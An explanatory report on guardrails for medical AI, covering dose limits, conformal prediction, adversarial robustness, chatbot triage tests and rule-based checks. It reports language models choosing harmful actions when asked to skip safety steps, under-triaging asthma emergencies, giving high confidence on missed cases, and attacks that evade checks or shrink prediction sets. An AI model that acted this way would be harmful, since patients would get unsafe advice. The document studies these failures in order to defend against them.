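For many treatments, one fixed dose range is too crude, because a dose that is safe for one patient is dangerous for another. The AI Clinician, a research system for sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), shows how people can set limits that depend on the patient's condition. It suggests doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. For every four-hour block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states, each with its own suggested doses. A small change in a reading can therefore move a patient to another state and change the doses.

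The system uses reinforcement learning, which looks for the decisions that earn the highest total reward. The original reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked whether the resulting advice was safe. Clinicians used their own expertise and published research to describe four decisions that were probably wrong. They did not try to define the right dose, because there is no agreed best treatment for sepsis. The table shows how often doctors made these four decisions in past records. Pressures are in mmHg, and arterial pressure is the average over a heartbeat.

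| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/hour of fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | Highest fluid dose (over 240 mL/hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

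Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, chosen by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made but only about 6% fewer than the original model recommended.

A training penalty discourages unsafe advice but does not prevent it. Software outside the model could check each recommendation against the four definitions and block all 18,929 unsafe ones, but the definitions don't specify what dose to recommend instead. For example, if the model recommends no treatment for a patient with very low blood pressure, the check shows only that some treatment is probably necessary. The practical choice is to refer blocked cases to a doctor, which would affect about one recommendation in 52.

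Some of the blocked advice might also have been right. Certain patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and doctors may leave low pressure untreated in someone who is dying. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude dying patients but expect that some remained. They also note that low blood pressure has no clear threshold, so these limits have borderline cases, as any rule with a cut-off does.

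Festor and colleagues showed that doctors can define and count dangerous advice before anyone uses a model on a ward, but not that patients would do better. The estimated value of the model's decisions fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors' decisions, but part of this fall comes directly from the new penalties. The study did not compare the outcomes of safe and unsafe decisions.

### Letting a classifier abstain

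When the output is a diagnosis rather than a number that can be clamped to a range, software can withhold it if the model's probability is close to the cut-off. In the earlier example of five patients, small changes moved patient B from 0.48 to 0.51 and patient C from 0.53 to 0.49, which reversed both decisions. If the software refers every patient with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 to a doctor, it refers both B and C before and after the changes.

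The referral band also has edges. A patient whose score rises from 0.44 to 0.46 goes from "no alert" to a referral, but that is much less serious than going from "no alert" to "alert", which requires the score to cross the whole band. A worst-case change to the input can easily do this. In the earlier linear example, changing each pixel by one grey level would raise a probability from 0.40 to 0.74.

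Developers can also choose the band to reach a target accuracy. The method, selective classification, gives an answer only if the model's highest probability is at least λ. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, describe a version that guarantees

P(answer is correct | highest probability ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted error rate. Developers choose λ using patients whose diagnoses they know, and the guarantee itself can fail with a small probability δ, which they also choose.

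Refusing to answer for more patients does not always give a stronger guarantee. Suppose the software answers for 300 test patients and gets all of them right. The developers can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. If a stricter λ leaves only 30 answers, all of them right, the same calculation gives a limit of 9.5%. Mehrtens and colleagues found that, on skin and tissue images, the accuracy they could guarantee fell beyond a certain share of refusals because too few cases remained.

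### Conformal prediction

Software can give a set of possible diagnoses instead of withholding an answer. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right diagnosis at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, which works with any model.

Suppose a clinic wants the set to miss the right diagnosis for at most 10% of patients. It collects 99 calibration cases, which are patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use in training. For each one, the software calculates a nonconformity score:

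s = 1 − probability the model gave to the right diagnosis

A high score means that the model did badly on that patient. The software sorts the scores and takes as its cut-off the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the error target, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80. For a new patient, the set then contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20.

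If the model scores a skin photograph 0.55 for a harmless mole, 0.35 for melanoma and 0.10 for everything else, the set contains both harmless mole and melanoma, so a doctor should examine the patient. If the model gives 0.93 for a harmless mole, the set contains only the harmless mole.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the 99 calibration cases, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the right diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets.

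The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. A new scanner, a new hospital or a different mix of diseases can break this assumption. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated networks on tissue images from some clinics and tested them on images from others. The prediction sets fell short of the guaranteed rate, and did so again when only the proportions of the diagnoses changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the rate, so each hospital would need its own labelled cases.

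### Which patients the average leaves out

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the method still meets the guarantee. In the skin images that Mehrtens and colleagues tested, the sets contained the right diagnosis too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles. A clinic can calibrate separately for each disease or group, but it needs enough cases of each.

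The average also depends on which calibration cases a clinic happens to collect. With 99 cases, the true rate varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it usually lies between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

When there are only two possible diagnoses, the sets can be almost useless. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways a model's sets could include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients. In one, 80% of patients get the right single diagnosis, 10% get a wrong one, and 10% get both. In the other, 90% of patients get both diagnoses and 10% get a wrong single one, so every definite answer is wrong. They therefore advise against a policy of accepting single-diagnosis sets and referring the rest. Selective classification suits that purpose better because it controls the accuracy of the answers the software gives.

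If the calibration photographs come from ordinary clinic use, the average already allows for the usual blur and tilt, but two slightly different photographs of the same mole may still produce different sets. In the example above, a change that lowered the log-odds of melanoma by 1.48 would reduce its probability from 0.35 to 0.11, and melanoma would drop out of the set.

Adversarial changes break exchangeability because an attacker searches for changes to new inputs, while the calibration cases are left unaltered. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes can drastically reduce how often the prediction sets contain the right answer. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that an attacker can instead leave the right answer in the set and add so many others that the set is of little use. Robust versions of conformal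 prediction keep the guarantee for every change up to a stated size, but they produce larger sets.

Another remedy is to alter the calibration cases in the same way. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, showed that stronger attacks during calibration make the sets contain the right answer more often. With a suitable strength, the rate can stay near its target, for example between 87% and 93%, over a range of attacks. In their analysis, a stronger calibration attack moves this range of attacks towards stronger ones but does not widen it, so the hospital has to guess how strong an attack it will face. Qian and Xing tested only a one-step attack, the kind that missed more effective attacks in Gabriel and Yusuf's X-ray experiment.

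### Agreement checks

Software can test for instability by running the model on several slightly different versions of the same input. If the decisions differ, the case goes to a person. Angelopoulos and Bates list the variation in a model's output under small random changes to the input as one possible measure of its uncertainty.

This works better when the software tries more versions. If a share q of plausible small changes would flip the decision, the probability that at least one of k independent versions flips it is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

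| Share of small changes that flip the decision | Detected with 5 versions | Detected with 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% |

The check is best at finding the cases where ordinary errors are most likely to matter. If the woman on the ward has an eCARTv5 score near 93, a similar check can show staff which of the 97 inputs to measure again. Software could raise and lower each input slightly, which takes 194 runs, and list the ones that move the score across the cut-off. If changing a breathing rate from 22 to 21 moves the score across, the nurse knows to count again. Some inputs summarise earlier readings, so the software should change the original reading and recalculate the inputs that depend on it. It would still miss cases where the score crosses the cut-off only when two inputs are wrong at once.

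Agreement checks give much less protection against attacks, because random changes rarely undo a change that someone has chosen carefully. In the experiment by Crawford and colleagues, most wrong answers from the standard search survived cropping and rotation, so an agreement check would have passed those pictures.

A model can also be consistently wrong. One model tested by Pias and colleagues hardly responded to dangerously fast breathing, so it would probably give the same answer for every version of a record from a patient breathing that fast.

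### A second opinion from a rule

A simple rule can catch this kind of error. Under NEWS2, a breathing rate of 25 or more breaths a minute is enough to trigger an urgent review. A hospital could let a learned model add alerts but not cancel that one. For a drug dose, software could compare the model's proposal with a standard formula and flag any large difference for review.

Combining two scores can increase either alerts or missed cases, as the Yale comparison of NEWS and eCARTv5 shows. If staff responded when either score reached its cut-off, they would miss at most 2,638 of the 16,693 deteriorations, the number that NEWS misses alone, and probably fewer. But they would receive alerts in at least 115,301 stays and possibly as many as 189,062, depending on how far the two scores overlap. Most of the reduction in alerts that made eCARTv5 attractive would disappear. If staff responded only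 when both scores reached their cut-offs, they would receive alerts in at most 73,761 stays but miss at least 2,704 deteriorations.

The second score is not fully independent of the first, because NEWS2 and eCARTv5 both use the breathing rate, so one miscount can make both wrong. A narrower rule that covers only the few readings nobody should ignore keeps most of the protection and adds fewer alerts.

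### Too many alerts

Every soft limit, referral and disagreement takes up someone's time, and people who see many needless alerts start to dismiss them without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. In the pump study by Souza and colleagues, staff dismissed about 27 soft-limit and rate-change alerts for every one that led them to change the program. Many of the dismissals were probably correct, because a planned dose increase can trigger the same warning as a typing error, but staff may dismiss the rare important alert just as quickly.

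A tighter limit can stop fewer errors than a looser one. Suppose 20 of 10,000 doses are wrong (invented figures). A loose limit flags 10 of them along with 100 correct doses, and staff act on 80% of the real errors it flags, so they stop 8. A tight limit flags 16 errors along with 2,000 correct doses. If staff act on only 40% of those errors, they stop about 6.

Hard limits avoid this problem because nobody can dismiss them with a keystroke, but they block treatment when they are wrong. A hospital should reserve them for doses that are not right for any patient. Soft limits suit doses that are unusual but sometimes necessary, and they work only if staff see few enough to think about each one.

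### Who sets the limits?

A developer knows how a model behaves in tests, but clinicians know which doses are dangerous, and the hospital knows how many referrals its staff can handle. Developers also have a reason to prefer a model that often refuses to answer if buyers see only the accuracy of the answers it gives. The clinic then has to find doctors for the patients whose cases the model refused. Choosing a 10% error target is also a clinical decision, since missing a melanoma does more harm than misclassifying a harmless mole.

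Someone who knows the patient has to set limits for that patient. In AIDCare, clinicians set each person's carbohydrate ratio and correction factor and lock them, so neither the software nor the patient can change them. Hospitals can set other limits for a whole ward, but they should test them first. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers tested limits for a neonatal intensive care unit. They reviewed 601 reported medication errors, 21 of which involved a wrong infusion rate, and used them to design 226 tests. The tests included infusion rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high and mix-ups between drugs, for imaginary babies of 1 kg and 3.5 kg.

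A hospital could test the limits on a learned model in the same way, by running them on past doses to count needless alerts, then inserting known errors to count how many the limits catch. After that, the override log becomes the best source of corrections. If staff override one limit almost every time, the limit is probably wrong, or the model is proposing a dose it should not.

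## How well do guardrails around medical language models hold?

A clamp on a dose works because doses are ordered numbers, so there is always a nearest permitted value. Sentences have no such order, so a program can't set a range for safe text or replace an unsafe answer with the nearest safe one. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, while two answers without a word in common can give a patient the same advice.

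Software therefore has to convert the text into something it can check, such as a drug name, a number or one of four levels of urgency, and it cannot check anything the conversion leaves out.

### From a patient's question to an answer

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, which reduces blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding.

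Software can check the message against a fixed rule before the model receives it. If both drug names appear, the software shows a warning, whatever the model answers. Anyone can read the rule and predict when it will apply, but it misses a patient who writes "blood thinner" and uses a brand name for ibuprofen. A rule that reacted to either drug alone would warn many people who don't need a warning.

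The software can also add instructions to the prompt, for example to consider drug interactions. This takes almost no work. But the instructions are just more input, which the model may not follow, so they are not a check outside the model.

Developers can require an answer in a fixed format, with separate fields for each drug, its dose and how soon the patient should see someone. A program rejects any answer with an empty field. It can then look up the drug names in a trusted list of interactions and block an answer that recommends a listed combination, such as ibuprofen with warfarin. A correctly formatted answer can still be wrong in every field, and the lookup catches only listed interactions.

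A second language model can read the question and the answer and judge whether the advice is safe. It may recognise that "blood thinner" could mean warfarin, which a simple list would miss. But it is also opaque and may make the same mistakes as the first model.

If any of these checks fails, the software can withhold the answer and refer the question to a pharmacist. This needs a pharmacist with time to reply, and the patient has to wait. People can also phrase a request to get past a check, so good results on ordinary messages don't show how well the check works against such requests.

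### Drug names in safety reports

Checks on text are easier to build for a narrow task. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim and colleagues, 2024) describes checks for one such task, pharmacovigilance, which is the continuing search for harmful effects of medicines and vaccines. A language model that invents or omits a detail in this work could distort a decision about a drug's safety.

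Hakim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guardrail. A structural guardrail keeps the output in a consistent format that other software can read. A semantic guardrail checks the output's meaning, and they want it to prevent certain errors absolutely. They call these errors "never events", the term British and American medical organisations use for wholly preventable incidents.

A wrong drug name is a natural candidate. Suppose a report describes a patient whose ankles swelled after taking amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and the model's summary names amiloride, a different drug. Software can use a drug dictionary to extract the set of names in the report, R, and the set in the summary, S, and pass the summary only if

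R = S

A simpler check would confirm only that each name in the summary is a real drug. The two checks catch different errors.

| Error in the summary | Every name is a real drug | R = S |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that does not exist | caught | caught |
| Amiloride in place of amlodipine | missed | caught |
| One of the patient's two drugs left out | missed | caught |
| Both drugs named, but the swelling blamed on the wrong one | missed | missed |

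If the dictionary is complete, including every brand name, abbreviation and common misspelling, the comparison can guarantee that no summary names a drug missing from the report. The summary can still be dangerously wrong, as the last row shows.

This comparison depends on having the report, but a chatbot's answer to a patient has no such source unless the software provides one. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of trusted documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested this on questions about clinical guidelines. With retrieval, the share of answers with a citation that a program could trace to a guideline rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. Another model, acting as judge, found invented content in 42%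 of answers without retrieval and 4% with it.

I would trust the citation figures more than the judge's accuracy scores. The researchers calibrated those scores against experts who could tell which answers used retrieval, so they treat the scores only as supporting evidence. A program calculated the citation figures directly from the search records. But a citation only shows which passage the answer refers to, so someone still has to check that the advice follows from it.

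The source can also be wrong. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, tests with more than a million prompts found that nine leading models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. A program that compared the answer with the note would find the claim in both and accept it.

### Two emergencies behind the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that answers health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing its advice on how urgently patients need care (triage). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

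The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results, vital signs and examination findings. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Each had to end with a letter standing for one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians decided the right answers. Half the vignettes had one right answer, and the other half, the edge cases, had two acceptable answers at adjacent levels of urgency.

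Only two of the scenarios were clear emergencies, so the 52% comes from 64 responses about two conditions. Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses | Advised to wait for a doctor's visit |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 (87.5%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 (15.6%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

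Over all six conditions, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of the share of emergencies the service misses in use, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) states that the service under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, but this is true only of the first two conditions.

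A peer reviewer similarly objected that the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests, because the 16 conditions rarely changed the advice.

The asthma result is still a serious failure. In one response, the service described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation but said this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Several others cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The service did much better on emergencies with classic signs than on one where the danger came from how the patient was getting worse.

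For patients who could safely stay at home, it gave the right advice in only 35% of responses and recommended unnecessary visits in the rest. It was right in 66% of these responses when it had test results and vital signs, which most people at home don't have, and in 5% when it didn't.

### When relatives play down the symptoms

In the edge cases, the advice differed from the answer to the unaltered vignette in 32 of 240 responses when the vignette included a remark from family or friends, compared with 8 of 240 when it did not. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6).

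This ratio does not mean that the remark made less urgent advice 11.7 times as likely. It counts any change in the advice, towards more or less urgent care. Of the 40 changes in both groups together, 21 were towards less urgent care, which is barely more than half. The counts themselves also give a smaller ratio:

(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5

The published ratio is larger because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same vignette. The increase of 10 percentage points is easier to interpret. Only three of the 480 responses to edge cases fell below the least urgent level that the physicians had accepted, so most changes were between two defensible answers. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, the remark had no statistically significant effect on under-triage, and the rate was slightly lower with the remark (13%) than without it (18%).

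### Did the answer format cause the errors?

Ramaswamy and colleagues prompted the service to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions. A reviewer suggested letting it answer freely and sorting the answers into the four levels afterwards. The researchers kept their format and acknowledged it as a limitation. They argued that real messages are less complete than their vignettes, so real errors are probably more common.

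*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the evaluation format causes some of the failures. Requiring a one-letter answer reduces graded advice to a single token, and language models behave differently when they pick a letter than when they write freely. The paper looks for the cause inside open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Internal features that respond to medical content were active while these models processed the patient's story but inactive when they chose the letter.

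This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from other models, so it does not show what happened in ChatGPT Health. The letter format did hide some advice that a real user would have read. In one ketoacidosis case, the chosen letter meant seeking care within 24 to 48 hours, but the text also told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if vomiting persisted.

However, the letter doesn't account for everything. The prompt asked for an explanation of up to 150 words before the letter, and in the asthma cases that explanation was already too reassuring. Someone who read only the explanation might also have waited.

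Developers use fixed answer formats as a guardrail because they make a model's answers easier to check, but requiring the model to choose a letter may make its advice worse. Developers can test for this by collecting free-text answers to the same cases, having clinicians assign each one a level of urgency, and comparing those levels with the model's lettered choices.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the test did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the model is continuously updated, according to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that typical users get better advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on real use that could settle that question, and an update could make triage worse as well as better.

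Other products may not have the same weakness. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, mostly erred on the side of caution. Sending too many people to hospital has drawbacks, but a tool that does so is less likely to leave someone with failing lungs at home.

### A crisis message that came and went

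ChatGPT Health has a separate guardrail for people at risk of suicide, a banner that links to an American crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios, each with and without test results and under the same 16 conditions.

| Patient's thoughts of suicide | Scenarios | Responses with the banner |
|---|---|---|
| Active, with a method in mind | 3 | 16 of 96 |
| Active, without a method | 3 | 23 of 96 |
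| Passive | 1 | 2 of 32 |

Mount Sinai describes the banner as inverted relative to risk because it appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases. The evidence for that pattern is thin. All 16 banners in the top row came from one scenario, and all 23 in the second row came from another. The supplement also classifies the thoughts in that second scenario as active, although the scenario's title calls them passive. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers report finding no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

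The evidence that the banner was unpredictable is much stronger. For one patient with a suicide method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. Normal results do not make a suicidal patient safer, so the guardrail had the same kind of instability that it should protect people from.

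A fixed rule that showed the banner after any mention of suicidal thoughts would avoid this. The banner would also appear for someone asking about a friend or a novel, but showing it unnecessarily does far less harm than leaving it out when someone needs it.

Referring uncertain answers to a person would have been a poor substitute for better triage, because the service's stated confidence averaged 79% when it gave the right level of urgency and 76% when it was wrong. Confidence ratings were even less useful in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026). The chatbots gave high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they failed to recognise an emergency, so a rule that referred only low-confidence answers would have missed all of those cases.

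### What a short reminder achieves

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest of the measures described above, and another Mount Sinai team has tested it on a very large scale. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models requests that conflicted with patient safety. In one case, a patient's chart recommended repeat blood tests within a week, and the request was to skip them to reduce workload. The model chose among four actions, two harmful and two safe.

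The reminder told the model to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. *Communications Medicine* published the study in September 2026.

| Cases | Harmful choices without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 501 written vignettes | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| 100 cases based on real discharge notes | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All 601 | 16.6% | 10.1% |

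The models produced 10,096,800 outputs, but most of these were repeats. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, there were three versions of the reminder and ten runs of each combination. The total is consistent with

601 cases × 20 models × 7 situations × 3 wordings × 4 reminder options × 10 runs

where the reminder options are none or one of the three versions. The 501 vignettes came from only 50 templates, so the study covers about 150 distinct cases. Its enormous number of outputs gives very narrow error margins for those cases, but says little about how different the results would be for others.

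The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases. Vignettes make up five-sixths of them, and the models handled vignettes much better. With equal numbers of each kind, the rate would have fallen from about 29% to 16%.

One of the seven situations was neutral, and the other six applied some kind of pressure, such as an order from a superior or a warning about the consequences of refusing. Pressure made little difference, although Omar and colleagues emphasise obedience to authority. Without a reminder, models chose a harmful action in 14.3% of neutral cases and 16.0% of cases with an order from a superior. These figures do not quite fit the overall rate of 16.6%, which is higher than the rate for any single situation, but the gap between neutral cases and those with an order is small either way. Most of the harmful choices would have happened without any pressure, because the models were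 just following the request.

The reminder had a larger effect than pressure and helped 19 of the 20 models, according to Market Business News's report on the published version. But the reminder was easy to follow in this test, because it was an instruction to verify or escalate and the safe options included actions of that kind. In ordinary work, models aren't given four choices that include the safe action.

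The experiment also included only unsafe requests, so it could not measure needless escalation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests on a ward are unsafe (invented figures). At the rates for discharge cases, the reminder would prevent about four harmful choices. If it also made the model question 5% of the 980 safe requests, staff would have to handle 49 extra queries. Adding cases in which following the request is correct would show whether this happens.

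In the published version, ten identical runs of a prompt all gave the same category of response 80.4% of the time. In some of the other cases, the responses switched between safe and harmful choices, so a hospital that tries a prompt once and gets a safe answer can't assume the next answer will be safe.

The models tested are also not the newest, since an earlier version of the study, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, appeared in November 2025. A reminder helped but did not solve the problem, which fits an older test in which the same hospital group put false medical details into 300 cases. Medical Economics (2025) reports that six models elaborated on such details in up to 83% of cases without safeguards, and that a cautionary prompt reduced but did not eliminate these errors.

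### Can anyone see where the guardrails belong?

The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) questions whether the comparison with roadside guardrails suits AI. An engineer on a mountain road can see the bend and the drop and put the barrier between them, but a language model's input and output spaces have too many dimensions for anyone to inspect them and confirm that the guardrails are well placed.

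A rough count shows the size of the problem. If a model has 50,000 possible tokens, the number of different answers of 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most of these are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to examine. NEWS2, by contrast, has 12,000 combinations of bands on the usual oxygen scale, and a person can check them all. The harmful answers are also scattered among the safe ones, because a single missing "not" can turn safe advice into dangerous advice.

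The white paper looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from York, takes a similar approach and proposes a safety case for the whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a triage chatbot, it would have to cover the model, its filters and the nurse who receives the referrals.

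The York argument is right about inspection, but a hospital can test a guardrail without mapping the whole space. It can run a random sample of real messages through the system and count the harmful answers that get through. If none of 3,000 messages produces one, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. This estimate holds only for messages like those in the sample and for harms that the reviewers can recognise.

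Layers of checks can be tested too, by inserting known errors and recording which check catches each one. The chance that two checks both miss an error is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If each of two checks misses 10% of errors and the misses are unrelated, 1% of errors get past both. If the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, 5% get past both. Two language models trained on similar text probably miss more of the same errors than a language model and a drug list do. Counting how many deliberately inserted errors get past both checks measures this overlap.

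In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) tested five language models with five rule-based checks around them. The checks covered the answer's format and completeness, whether the model had exceeded its authority, its use of software tools, and whether its answers stayed consistent across related inputs. If an answer failed a check, the software prompted the model to repair it. If the repair failed, the software could replace the answer with a message referring the user to a clinician.

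With this referral in place, at most 6% of the outputs users received from any model broke a rule. The need for referral varied far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed almost no referrals, while fewer than half of the answers from Qwen 7B, a small open model, reached the user. Without referral, the share of rule-breaking outputs ranged from 0% to 50%. Models that often got the format wrong did worst, because the repair step needed a readable answer. A "critic" meant to route answers before the other checks added nothing, and its AUROC of 0.632 was not far above random ranking.

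However, counting broken rules does not fully measure harm. A system could avoid breaking any rules by replacing every answer with "consult your provider", but it would not help anyone. Wu and colleagues had an emergency physician review 50 outputs from a larger model, Llama 70B, which had reached a rule-breaking rate of 0.0% on 2,935 scenarios based on patients at three hospital sites. The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted outputs as harmful, but all of them lacked critical information.

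Of the 30 outputs that had passed every check, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. The five checks did not cover clinical reasoning, so outputs with these errors could still pass them all. With only 30 outputs and one reviewer, the true share of harmful outputs could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. If a review of 300 outputs found the same share, the range would narrow to between 13% and 21%.

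## Could a provably stable or readable model replace guardrails?

Guardrails leave the model unchanged. A developer, or a hospital that has not yet chosen a product, can try to improve the model instead. One approach is to make its answers stable, ideally with a proof. The other is to use a model that people can read.

### Training on the worst changes

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a model more stable. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

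min over θ of E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ)]

where x is an image, y is the correct answer and δ is any change up to a chosen size. For each batch of images, the training program first searches for the changes that increase the model's error most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed images. If the search takes ten steps, training costs roughly eleven times as much as usual.

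*SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies this method to Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, using about 89,000 questions on eight kinds of medical image. The attack changed the images but not the questions.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| After ordinary training | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| After adversarial training | 92.8% | 82.3% |

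Ordinary training made the model more accurate but much more fragile, as the fragile-features account would predict. Adversarial training reversed most of the increase in fragility, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.7 percentage points, or about 270 extra wrong answers in every 10,000.

With these figures, adversarial training gives more correct answers overall only if attackers have altered more than about 4.5% of the images. It might also help with ordinary changes such as blur or a new scanner, but the experiment did not test those.

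The 82.3% is also not a guarantee, because the test used the same type of many-step attack as the training, and other attacks might succeed more often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the failure of one attack does not prove that others will fail. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust.

### Voting over noisy copies

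A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a given answer. Cohen and colleagues obtain one by randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of an image and adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of σ to every value in each copy. It then runs the model on all the copies and gives the most common answer.

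Let pA be the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. Distance here means ordinary straight-line distance, with each colour value between 0 and 1.

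The proof works because the noise is much larger than the change it protects against. On an image with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, about 300 times R. If someone moves the original image by 0.2, the noisy copies of the new image look almost the same as the noisy copies of the old one, so the votes can't change much. With two classes, a change of length d can reduce the winner's share at most to

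Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

For pA = 0.9, a change of 0.2 leaves the winner with at least 68% of the votes, and a change of 0.32 leaves it with at least 50%. With a larger change, the winner may lose. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger distance.

In practice, the software has to estimate pA from a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, pA is at least about 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, and R falls slightly to 0.31. If the vote is too close, the software gives no prediction.

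### What a distance of 0.32 covers

Changing every value by one grey level, as in the earlier pixel example, moves the image a distance of 1.52, so this certificate does not cover that change. The table gives the lengths of some other changes to an image of the same size.

| Change | Distance | Covered by R = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| One grey level on 5,000 of the 150,528 values | 0.28 | yes |
| A tenth of the values change by 0.1, as a slight rotation might cause | 12.3 | no |
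| Nine pixels become darker by 0.05 | 0.26 | yes |

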